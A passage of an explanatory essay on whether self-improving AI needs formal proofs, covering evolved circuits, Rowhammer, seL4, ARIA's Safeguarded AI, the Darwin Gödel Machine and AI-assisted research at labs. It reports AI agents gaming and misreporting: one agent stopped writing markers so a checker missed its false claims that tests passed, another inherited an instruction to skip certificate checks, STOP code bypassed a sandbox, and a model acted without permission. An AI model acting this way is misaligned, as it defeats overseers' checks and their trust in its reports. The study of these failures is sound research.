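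Thompson started with 50 random designs, each 1,800 bits long. He loaded each one onto the physical chip, played it five seconds of tones and scored the output. He made each new generation from the better designs, with small random changes. He ran 5,000 generations, or 250,000 trials and about two weeks of tones. By the end, the circuit gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other.

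To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of individual cells constant. He could do this to about two thirds of them without affecting the circuit. A few of the remaining cells had no chain of connections to the output, so according to the digital description they could not affect it. Yet holding their outputs constant made the circuit work worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. The circuit also worked less well on another part of the same chip, and it failed at temperatures far from those at which it had evolved.

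In the digital description, each cell computes a simple logical function of its inputs and affects only the cells it connects to. One could prove from this description that holding an unconnected cell at a constant value changes nothing. The proof would be valid, but its conclusion would be false of Thompson's chip.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using an evolutionary algorithm to connect transistors on a circuit board. They wanted to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal, but some of the successful designs were radio receivers. These circuits used the tracks on the board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, then passed the signals to the output. Even a perfect model of the board would not have predicted this unless it also included those computers.

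Evolution selected designs that used these effects because Thompson tested the designs on real hardware. If he had scored them in a digital simulator, no design could have gained from a stray electromagnetic effect. Such effects might still disrupt a circuit designed in a simulator once it ran on a real chip, but only by accident.

People can also search for these effects deliberately. Ordinary computer memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. Reading one row over and over can disturb the charge in the next row and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers reported in 2014 that most of the memory modules they tested were vulnerable, and attackers can use the flipped bits to take control of a computer. A program can therefore deliberately violate the axiom that a memory cell keeps its value until the next write. Tegmark and Omohundro describe another attack,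 in which somebody hides an extra capacitor in a chip. A rarely used instruction charges the capacitor a little each time it runs, and the capacitor opens a back door once it is full.

The seL4 kernel shows what such effects mean for verified software. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of memory. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, reports that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. Its developers state that the proof assumes the hardware works correctly, along with the code that starts the machine and a small amount of code written directly in processor instructions. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be trusted or switched off. The proof that seL4 keeps one program's data secret from another doesn't cover timing leaks.

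Rowhammer breaks the assumption about hardware. Even when the kernel correctly confines a program to its own memory, the program can flip bits outside that memory just by reading its own. The proof still has value. Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA funded verified flight-control software, some of which ran on a manned helicopter. Nora Ammann, who directs a British government research programme on verification, reports that expert attackers could not break the software.

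### Can anyone model enough of the world?

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who doubts that provably safe AI is feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that present theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those limits. That seems right for most machines. Thompson's circuit and Rowhammer both depended on known electromagnetic effects that the digital descriptions left out.

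Things without equations as good as those for the tank are harder to model. Nobody can derive from basic laws whether a new molecule will poison people. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, since the answer also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data. Their examples become less convincing as they grow more ambitious. When an AI translates a program into another language, the specification is that both versions behave alike, but when it designs ways to stabilize the climate, the specification includes the health of the ecosystem, which has no accepted formal definition. They also point out that an easily measured substitute for health or harm may work in normal conditions and then fail when a capable system optimizes for it.

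They reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate enough world models must then be possible. But an attacker can manage with a much smaller model than a verifier needs, just as a burglar needs to know about only one unlocked window, while anyone who guarantees that the house is secure has to know about every way in.

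Dalrymple and colleagues also say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because people are more likely to think of a leak if "at least 100 litres" is on a list. However, a test can cover things that nobody has thought of. When Thompson tested his circuit, the result included the influence of the unconnected cells before he knew about it. The test didn't cover other chips or other temperatures, which a proof from an adequate model could have covered.

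Conservative models help with the kinds of error that the modeller expected. If the tank's heater delivers 10 kilowatts instead of 7, the water still reaches only about 79.9 degrees, because the rule left a margin. But a margin for the heater's power, however large, does not help if the thermometer falls out of the tank.

A less obvious weakness of the probability bound is that it treats model errors as chance events with a known maximum rate, which people would normally estimate from ordinary operation. But an optimizing system does not choose its actions at random. If it learns from real-world results, it may come to favour actions for which the model is wrong, as evolution did on Thompson's chip. If it searches only inside the model, it may pick actions that the model overrates. In both cases, ε could be far higher for the chosen actions than for ordinary ones. Monitoring would help only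 with errors that show up in the sensors early enough for the backup to act.

Restricting the domain is probably the proponents' best reply. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, that a DNA machine cannot make certain pathogens, or that an AI chip stops working after a set date. Such a chip would limit even a self-improving program without any model of what the program does, although the chip and the clock would have to resist tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems. Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for his ideas and comments, takes a similar middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that he likes formal verification but that many papers on it claim too much.

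### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple launched it, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* pages list 22 funded projects on the underlying theory, most of them at universities. In 2025, nine more teams started work on methods for giving AI systems quantitative guarantees in safety-critical uses (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

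The programme has since changed direction. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed its own machine-learning systems and moved the £18 million to software tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the first priority.

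The original plan for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA now considers that assumption false, according to its programme page. This is a further problem for the bounding claim even if every proof is correct, because a gatekeeper limits only the systems that people run behind it.

The new focus suits formal methods better, because software has exact rules and a bug can be expensive. At seL4's rate of about 340 lines per person-year, verifying a million lines would take some 2,900 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the length. AI may greatly reduce this effort. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which ordinary AI models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Faster proof search does not solve the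 problem of getting the specification and the assumptions right for a real system, which she says remains hard.

ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) describes formal methods as proof that a system's behaviour is "confined to its specification". An independent team is to attack the projects' output in every eight-week cycle, which is a sensible way to look for anything the specifications missed.

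For physical systems, the revised plan still includes a design much like the tank with its fixed switch. A main controller works alongside a monitor and a backup controller, and the guarantee covers the three together. ARIA has not yet reported a finished controller of this kind. The team working on medicine supply has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

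## Self-rewriting agents that test their changes instead of proving them

The Gödel machine may switch to a new program only after proving that the switch is worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the self-rewriting program but replaces the proofs with tests. The program changes its own code, tries the new version on programming tasks and uses the scores to choose which version to change next. In a run of about two weeks, its success rate on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. It has no axioms about its code or hardware, and it proves nothing about the effects of a change before making it. It is therefore a direct counterexample to the strong claim that self-improving software must work through a formal model of its own changes.

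### The archive and the loop

The program improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. In the main experiment, the model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

An archive stores every working agent so far. Each round has five steps:

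1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks. Its score is the share it solves.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

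An agent can therefore join with a lower score than its parent's. The score matters in step 1, where an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

> 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children)

Here *children* is the number of working agents that an agent has already produced. Suppose the archive holds three agents. A solves half the tasks and has no children, B also solves half but has four children, and C solves a fifth and has none. The formula gives them weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.047, so A has a 77% chance of being the next parent, B has 15% and C has 7%. Weak agents keep a chance because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better agent later. Twice in the main run, an ancestor of the best agent scored lower than its own parent.

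### Gains and ablations

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from Python projects, and an agent succeeds if its fix passes tests that it can't see. Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages. The program ran for 80 rounds on each. The team also ran versions with one part of the method missing or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
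|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Many of the improvements were ordinary engineering. The agents gained tools for viewing part of a file and for replacing one piece of text instead of the whole file. They also started attempting a task several times and having a language model choose the best attempt.

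The archive seems to have mattered most, since the score barely moved without it. In the fourth version, the agent that writes the changes never improved, yet the score on SWE-bench Verified still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents write the changes added another 11 points, but some of that gain may come from extra spending, because the full run cost about $22,000 and the fourth version about $10,000.

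The scores also depend partly on luck. An agent that can solve half of such tasks will usually score between about 37% and 63% on a random 60 of them, and the program searches for the highest score, which favors lucky agents. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the whole benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the agents did improve, but by about a third less on the whole benchmark than on the search tasks.

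Some of the improvement carried over to other models and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one 59.5%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. But with other models, the best Polyglot agent beat the first agent by little more than one point, which could easily be chance.

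The language model, the archive rules and the scoring method stayed the same throughout. Changing the model would have meant training it, which costs far more than editing the code around it. Zhang and colleagues also left the archive rules alone to save computing power, although an agent could in principle edit them, since they are code.

The agents ran in a sandbox with a time limit and restricted network access, and the team could inspect every change afterwards. These limits did not come from a model of the program's changes either.

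### An agent that defeated the check

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the agents. When Claude had a very long history to read, it sometimes reported that tests had all passed when it had not run anything. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the history whenever a tool really ran. Claude's false reports imitated the history, including the markers, so a checking program searched for markers in Claude's own text. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for having no false reports and one for using tools in every call to Claude.

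One agent reached the perfect score after two changes. It had stopped writing the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. It still made false reports, but with no markers to imitate, the reports no longer contained any, so the checker didn't detect them. The next best agent scored 1.67 without disabling the check.

The team had hidden the checking program from the agents, having found that this kind of manipulation was more common when the agents could see it. That was not enough here because the check relied on markers written by code that the agents could edit. The loop keeps whatever scores well, and disabling a check can take a much smaller change than fixing the fault. jacobt had worried about a flaw in his scorer for the same reason.

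### Errors in the benchmark

A score can also mislead without any manipulation. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had screened its tasks, which were all supposed to be solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

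A task's tests specify what counts as a solution, and like any specification, they can be wrong. The sorting specification accepted an empty list because it required too little. Many of the faulty SWE-bench tests require too much, such as a function name that the problem report never mentions. An agent gets no credit on such a task for a correct fix alone, but it can raise its score by guessing what the test's author had in mind.

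Faulty tests and memorised answers do not invalidate the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, because they could have helped or hurt both the first and last agents, which faced the same tasks with the same language model. But because of them, a score of 50% has no exact meaning, and a long search might start to exploit the faults.

Faults can also pass from one version to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with Hyperagents, a later self-rewriting system. Some of its benchmark tasks used websites whose security certificates no outside authority had signed. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which helped on those tasks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

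### Earlier and later systems

The idea of keeping changes that work when tested is much older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified and tested its own rules of thumb. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

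In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues automated much of this human work in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They wrote a short program, the improver, that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Then they ran the improver on its own code. With GPT-4, later improvers did better than the first, and some used search methods that GPT-4 had proposed, such as genetic algorithms. With weaker models, the improver got worse. Some of the code the models wrote bypassed the sandbox. The underlying model never changed, so Zelikman and colleagues did not consider this full recursive self-improvement.

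*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), published around the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also reports success with the basic method. Its agent edited its own code and raised its score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified from 17% to 53%.

Later systems let the agent change more of itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failed task into a proposal for the next change. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agent edit this procedure too.

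Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, change how the program chooses parents. They found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their program therefore counts the results of an agent and all its descendants together:

> successes of the whole family / (successes + failures of the whole family)

For example, agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 15 each, so the family's rate is 60/180, or 33%. Agent B solves only 24, but its children solve 33 and 36, so its family's rate is 93/180, or 52%. B is the better parent by the family's rate, although A would be chosen if only the agents' own scores counted.

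The family's rate estimates how a change affects everything that follows, which is what a Gödel machine would try to prove. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) point out that knowing this effect exactly would be enough to implement a Gödel machine, as long as the test stays the same. A real program has only the results of existing descendants, which it uses to predict future results without a formal model of why some families do better.

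Iacob and colleagues also let the program change the test. Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic score, so another AI agent has to judge the results. Their system improves the judges along with the agents they judge. It divides a run into periods and keeps the judge fixed within each one. During the period, it tests possible replacements on cases that people have already decided, such as papers accepted or rejected. If the best candidate beats the current judge, it takes over at the end of the period, and the system erases every score that depended on the old judge.

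The whole process depends on the human decisions, but measurement errors can still let a worse judge replace a better one. If each judge's measured accuracy is within 3 points of its true accuracy on the fixed cases, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse than the judge it replaces. These losses could add up over several replacements if each comparison uses new measurements.

The best agent from this system solved 82.1% of a set of programming tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a comparable search with a fixed test. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the system's writers, up from 21.8%. This shows that the writers became better at satisfying AI reviewers, but people might not have liked the papers as much. The judges in the search also needed correction. After the system penalised new judges for accepting machine-written papers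 that an earlier judge had passed, it found one that was equally strict with human and machine work.

### What the published evidence supports

A better final agent does not show that the program has become better at improving agents. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked how often researchers test the second claim. They read 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving:

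- 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing it.
- 22% ran the whole process at least twice more and tested the results independently.
- 26 studies claimed that the improvement procedure itself had got better, but only 4 of them made a comparison that could isolate this.

They recommend a swap test, which for the Darwin Gödel Machine would mean giving the first and last agents the same code to improve, with the same budget, and comparing the results. Comparing the full system with the version in which the first agent makes all the changes comes close, but by the end of the two runs the agents are editing different code. That comparison shows whether a run goes better when the editor can change, but not how much better the last editor is than the first.

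Chen and colleagues also mention a robotics study in which successive changes passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task. In another study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, but a hidden check showed no increase in correct answers.

Even with these gaps, one well-tested example is enough to refute the strong necessity claim. The gaps matter for the weaker claim about reliability, because most of this research shows that a search with many attempts can find a better program, not that each change in a long series is a real gain. About half of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could no longer edit code properly, and the program discarded them.

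### A fixed budget for errors

The Statistical Gödel Machine is a compromise between proof and simple testing that accepts strong statistical evidence in place of a proof. Wu and colleagues decide in advance on a total risk δ of *ever* adopting a change that does not help. The first test gets a part α₁ of δ, the second gets α₂, and so on, and each part limits the chance that its test passes a change that does not help. The parts add up to at most δ, so the total risk stays within δ however many changes the program tries.

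Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives an idea of how much testing this takes. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the trials are independent, then after n trials

> P(measured average − true average ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Suppose we know the old program's average score exactly, and we adopt the new program if it does better by at least 0.02. We accept a risk of 0.001 of being fooled by a new program that is really no better. Then

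> e^(−2n × 0.0004) = 0.001, so n = ln(1000) / 0.0008 ≈ 8,635

If we don't know the old program's average, we can run both programs on each task and look at the difference. This difference can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so it takes four times as many trials to be equally sure. Spreading the risk of 0.001 evenly over 100 changes leaves only 0.00001 for each, which raises the numbers again:

| | A single change | Each of 100 changes |
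|---|---|---|
| Allowed risk | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Trials if the old average is known | 8,635 | 14,392 |
| Trials if both programs run on every task | 34,539 | 57,565 |

Making the risk a hundred times smaller takes only about two thirds more trials per change, because n depends on the logarithm of the risk. Even so, one hundred changes take over 1.4 million trials, even when the old average is always known. By comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine judged each of its agents on at most 200 tasks.

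The numbers in the table also protect only against accepting bad changes. A new program that is better by exactly 0.02 would meet the 0.02 threshold only about half the time. To accept it nine times out of ten while keeping the risk of accepting a bad change at 0.001, we would need a lower threshold and about 21,500 trials.

Confirming a gain of 0.002 takes a hundred times as many trials as confirming a gain of 0.02. A long series of improvements has to include small gains, because a score between 0 and 1 has room for at most 50 gains of 0.02. Fallenstein's emulation was to make a billion changes with a total risk of 1%. If each change had to raise such a score, the average gain could be at most a billionth, and confirming one gain of that size would take more than 10¹⁹ trials, or about 400 million years at a thousand trials a second. Testing can therefore make a short series of substantial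 changes reliable, but not an enormous series of tiny ones.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that adjusts a routine for calculating integrals. In one setting, a version that adopted anything that looked better on eight tasks made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none and ended with a slightly better program, but it needed about nine times as many trials. A simpler rule that allowed each change a 5% risk, with no shared budget, did just as well with fewer trials. In simulations with weaker evidence, the shared budget prevented errors, though most of these were changes that made no difference. It also blocked useful changes, so the final programs were worse than under the simpler rule.

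They also used it to train an image classifier. The first proposed change raised accuracy by about 12 points on 25,000 confirmation trials, and the system adopted it. The second had scored 0.4 points higher during development, but the old and new classifiers did almost equally well on new trials, so the system kept the old one.

### When the tests do not resemble use

The guarantee covers only tasks of the kind used in the tests. Suppose 95% of the test tasks are short and 5% are long, while in real use half are long. A change raises the score by 0.04 on short tasks and lowers it by 0.20 on long ones. The expected results are

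> in the tests: 0.95 × 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.028
>
> in use: 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.20 = −0.08

The change passes the tests but makes the program worse. More trials would only make us more certain that the change improves the test results. If the program's work keeps shifting towards long tasks, many changes may fail together in this way, and the error budget will show nothing unusual.

Having too few tasks causes a similar problem. A system can run 14,392 trials on a benchmark of 500 tasks by drawing tasks at random with repeats, but the result then applies only to the average over those 500 tasks, so a program can pass by learning their answers.

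The scoring program, the test data and the record of how much risk remains must also stay out of the program's reach. Wu and colleagues call these parts the protected verification layer and say that any change to them needs its own justification. This protection is needed because a statistical test would have approved the change made by the agent that stopped writing markers, since its score really did rise.

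The method limits the chance of adopting changes that don't raise the average score, but it doesn't restrict what the adopted programs do. If the score does not count deleted files, a program that solves more tasks and sometimes deletes a file can pass every test.

### Learned models and limits on learning

A program can also model its own operation without hand-written axioms. Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues built one and described it in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). It starts with a small amount of code and some goals from its designers, and learns many small models from experience. Each model links one pattern to another, so the program can use it forwards to predict what will follow from a situation, or backwards to turn a goal into a smaller goal that would lead to it. The program tracks how often each model is right and drops those that do badly. It also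 observes its own models at work and learns models of them, which help it decide what to spend its time on. A prototype learned to speak and gesture in interviews by observing people.

The system derives predictions from these models mechanically, so they are formal models in a broad sense. But it learned them, and any of them may be false. This example supports the view that a self-model is useful for self-improvement, but it weakens the case that such a model guarantees the system will stay bounded. The system is "bounded" because its designers made certain parts unchangeable, whatever its models predict.

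A program that learns has another reason to limit its changes. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) considers an agent that may redesign how it learns and accepts any redesign that raises its utility. Such changes can gradually destroy its ability to learn from examples. The important quantity is capacity, which is roughly the number of examples that the agent could fit perfectly even if their labels were random. As a rough guide, performance on known and new examples differs by no more than about

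> √(capacity / number of examples)

With 10,000 examples and a capacity of 100, the limit is 0.1, so good results on known examples are informative. If the agent keeps adding capacity because each addition improves its results, its capacity may reach 10,000. The limit is then 1, which rules out nothing. The agent may have memorised the examples, like the candidate in jacobt's oracle that looked up stored answers.

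The paper proves that guarantees of this general kind survive self-modification exactly when the capacity the agent can ever reach has a fixed upper limit. It recommends accepting a change only if it clearly improves results on separate test examples and keeps capacity below the limit. The capacity limit is an invariant that a program can check without predicting what the change will do. It may be stricter than necessary, since large neural networks often do well on new examples even though they have enough capacity to memorise all their training examples.

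## AI laboratories that use models to build the next models

The Darwin Gödel Machine left its language model unchanged, but the large AI laboratories train new models, and by 2026 they used existing models for much of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how people and models divide the work. People choose the goals, such as faster training. Claude writes the code, runs the experiments and works out which changes help. People then decide what goes into the next training run, and the resulting model can take over Claude's part.

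Claude does best when the goal comes with a score. Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures depend heavily on how much room the starting program leaves for improvement, and that real training has not sped up by the same amount.

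In another experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

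In both cases Claude improved something by trial, with a score in place of a proof.

### What a training step changes

A model's behaviour comes mainly from its parameters, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts them by gradient descent, a method that repeats one small calculation a huge number of times:

> new θ = θ − η × (slope of the loss at θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, the loss measures the model's errors on some examples, and η sets the size of the step.

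Suppose a model has a single parameter and answers θ × x when given the number x. In the only training example, x is 2 and the correct answer is 6. The loss is the squared error, (2θ − 6)², and its slope is 4 × (2θ − 6). If θ is 1, the model answers 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With η = 0.05, one step gives

> θ = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The model now answers 3.6, and the loss dropped to 5.76. The step also changed the model's answer for x = 10 from 10 to 18, although no training example includes 10. The loss does not show whether this second change is good or bad.

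The side effect is easy to see here because the model is just θ × x. A language model uses its parameters for many tasks, so a step that improves its debugging may slightly change how it answers medical questions or whether it admits mistakes. The rule for the step is still exact, and a computer can run the new model on any prompt. But it can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads, allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of only 20 tokens. A proof could cover them all, but nobody has a formal definition of honesty, for example, in terms of a model's parameters or outputs.

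People who claim that a formal model is necessary tend to confuse a description of a change with a model of its effects. A laboratory has an exact description of every training step, because the step is a computer program, but it has no formal model from which to derive the step's effect on behaviour. The computer on the Game of Life grid was in a similar position, but it did not act without a proof, while a laboratory trains the model before testing it.

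Treating the loss as a formal model gives the claim some support, since calculus guarantees that a small enough step lowers the loss on the examples used to calculate it, unless the slope is zero. But the guarantee covers only those examples, and Pu and colleagues cite evidence that even training on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

Much of the training of advanced models is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scorer rewards the results, and gradient steps make the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the scorer has a flaw, training can change the model's parameters so that it exploits the flaw.

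### How much of the work models do

Anthropic can attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code it merged to production in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggested in July that AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job, and that much of it may be low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, worth only 5% to 20% as much. If seven of an engineer's eight units of code are each worth a tenth of a unit of the old kind,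 the total is worth 1.7 units.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February, and none had reached AL5. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so the index depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

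OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Even so, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on such agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart from the post that Willison (2026) describes on his blog.

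By the end of September, neither company had reported a sustained doubling of its overall research speed. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

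METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after 11 weeks of reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's earlier statements.

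The estimate is uncertain. Including other laboratories' models lowers it to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It is also based on tasks with clear answers, where models may improve faster than on other work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

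People still choose what to improve, and it is unclear how soon models could do that well. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked Mythos Preview for a next step. A Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had already chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) quotes Zitong Yang, whose Stanford doctoral thesis was on self-improving AI, as saying that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification", because models can't yet evaluate their own results well enough.

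Even so, these figures count against the strong necessity claim, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's results did. People are still part of the process, so this is not yet a program improving itself alone, but those people have no formal model of how training changes behaviour either.

### What scaling laws predict

Laboratories do have one useful mathematical model of training. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it increase. For computing power C, the curve has roughly the form

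> loss = a × C^(−b)

Researchers find a and b by fitting the curve to small training runs, and can then estimate the loss of a large run before paying for it. If a is 4 and b is 0.05, ten times the computing power lowers the loss from 4 to 3.57, and another factor of ten lowers it to 3.18. Researchers found this pattern by experiment, and no axiom implies that it must continue.

Better training methods have the same effect on the loss as more computers. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls them compute multipliers in a video for investors that Willison transcribed in November 2026. With a multiplier of 4, a model that used to need 100 units of computing needs only 25. Two such improvements give a multiplier of 16 if they don't interfere with each other. Brown expects that Claude will eventually find compute multipliers entirely by itself.

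The curve predicts the loss but not how the model will behave. For text, the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that on one token in a million, this probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001. The average rises by

> ln(900) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.000007

Nobody would notice this on the curve. But the token might be the "not" in "I have not run the tests".

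Measuring how well a model predicts can still help people decide when to take more care. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal, reported on 1 December, that laboratories should have to show adequate safeguards each time their models reach an agreed threshold. One of the measures would be perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. If the loss falls from 4 to 3.57, perplexity falls from about 55 to about 35. Such a drop may mean that a model has become more capable, but it doesn't show how the model will use that capability.

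### Tests, thresholds and monitors

A laboratory has to test a model to find out how it behaves. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The tests limited what OpenAI released, but the company still hoped to train later models from the same base model.

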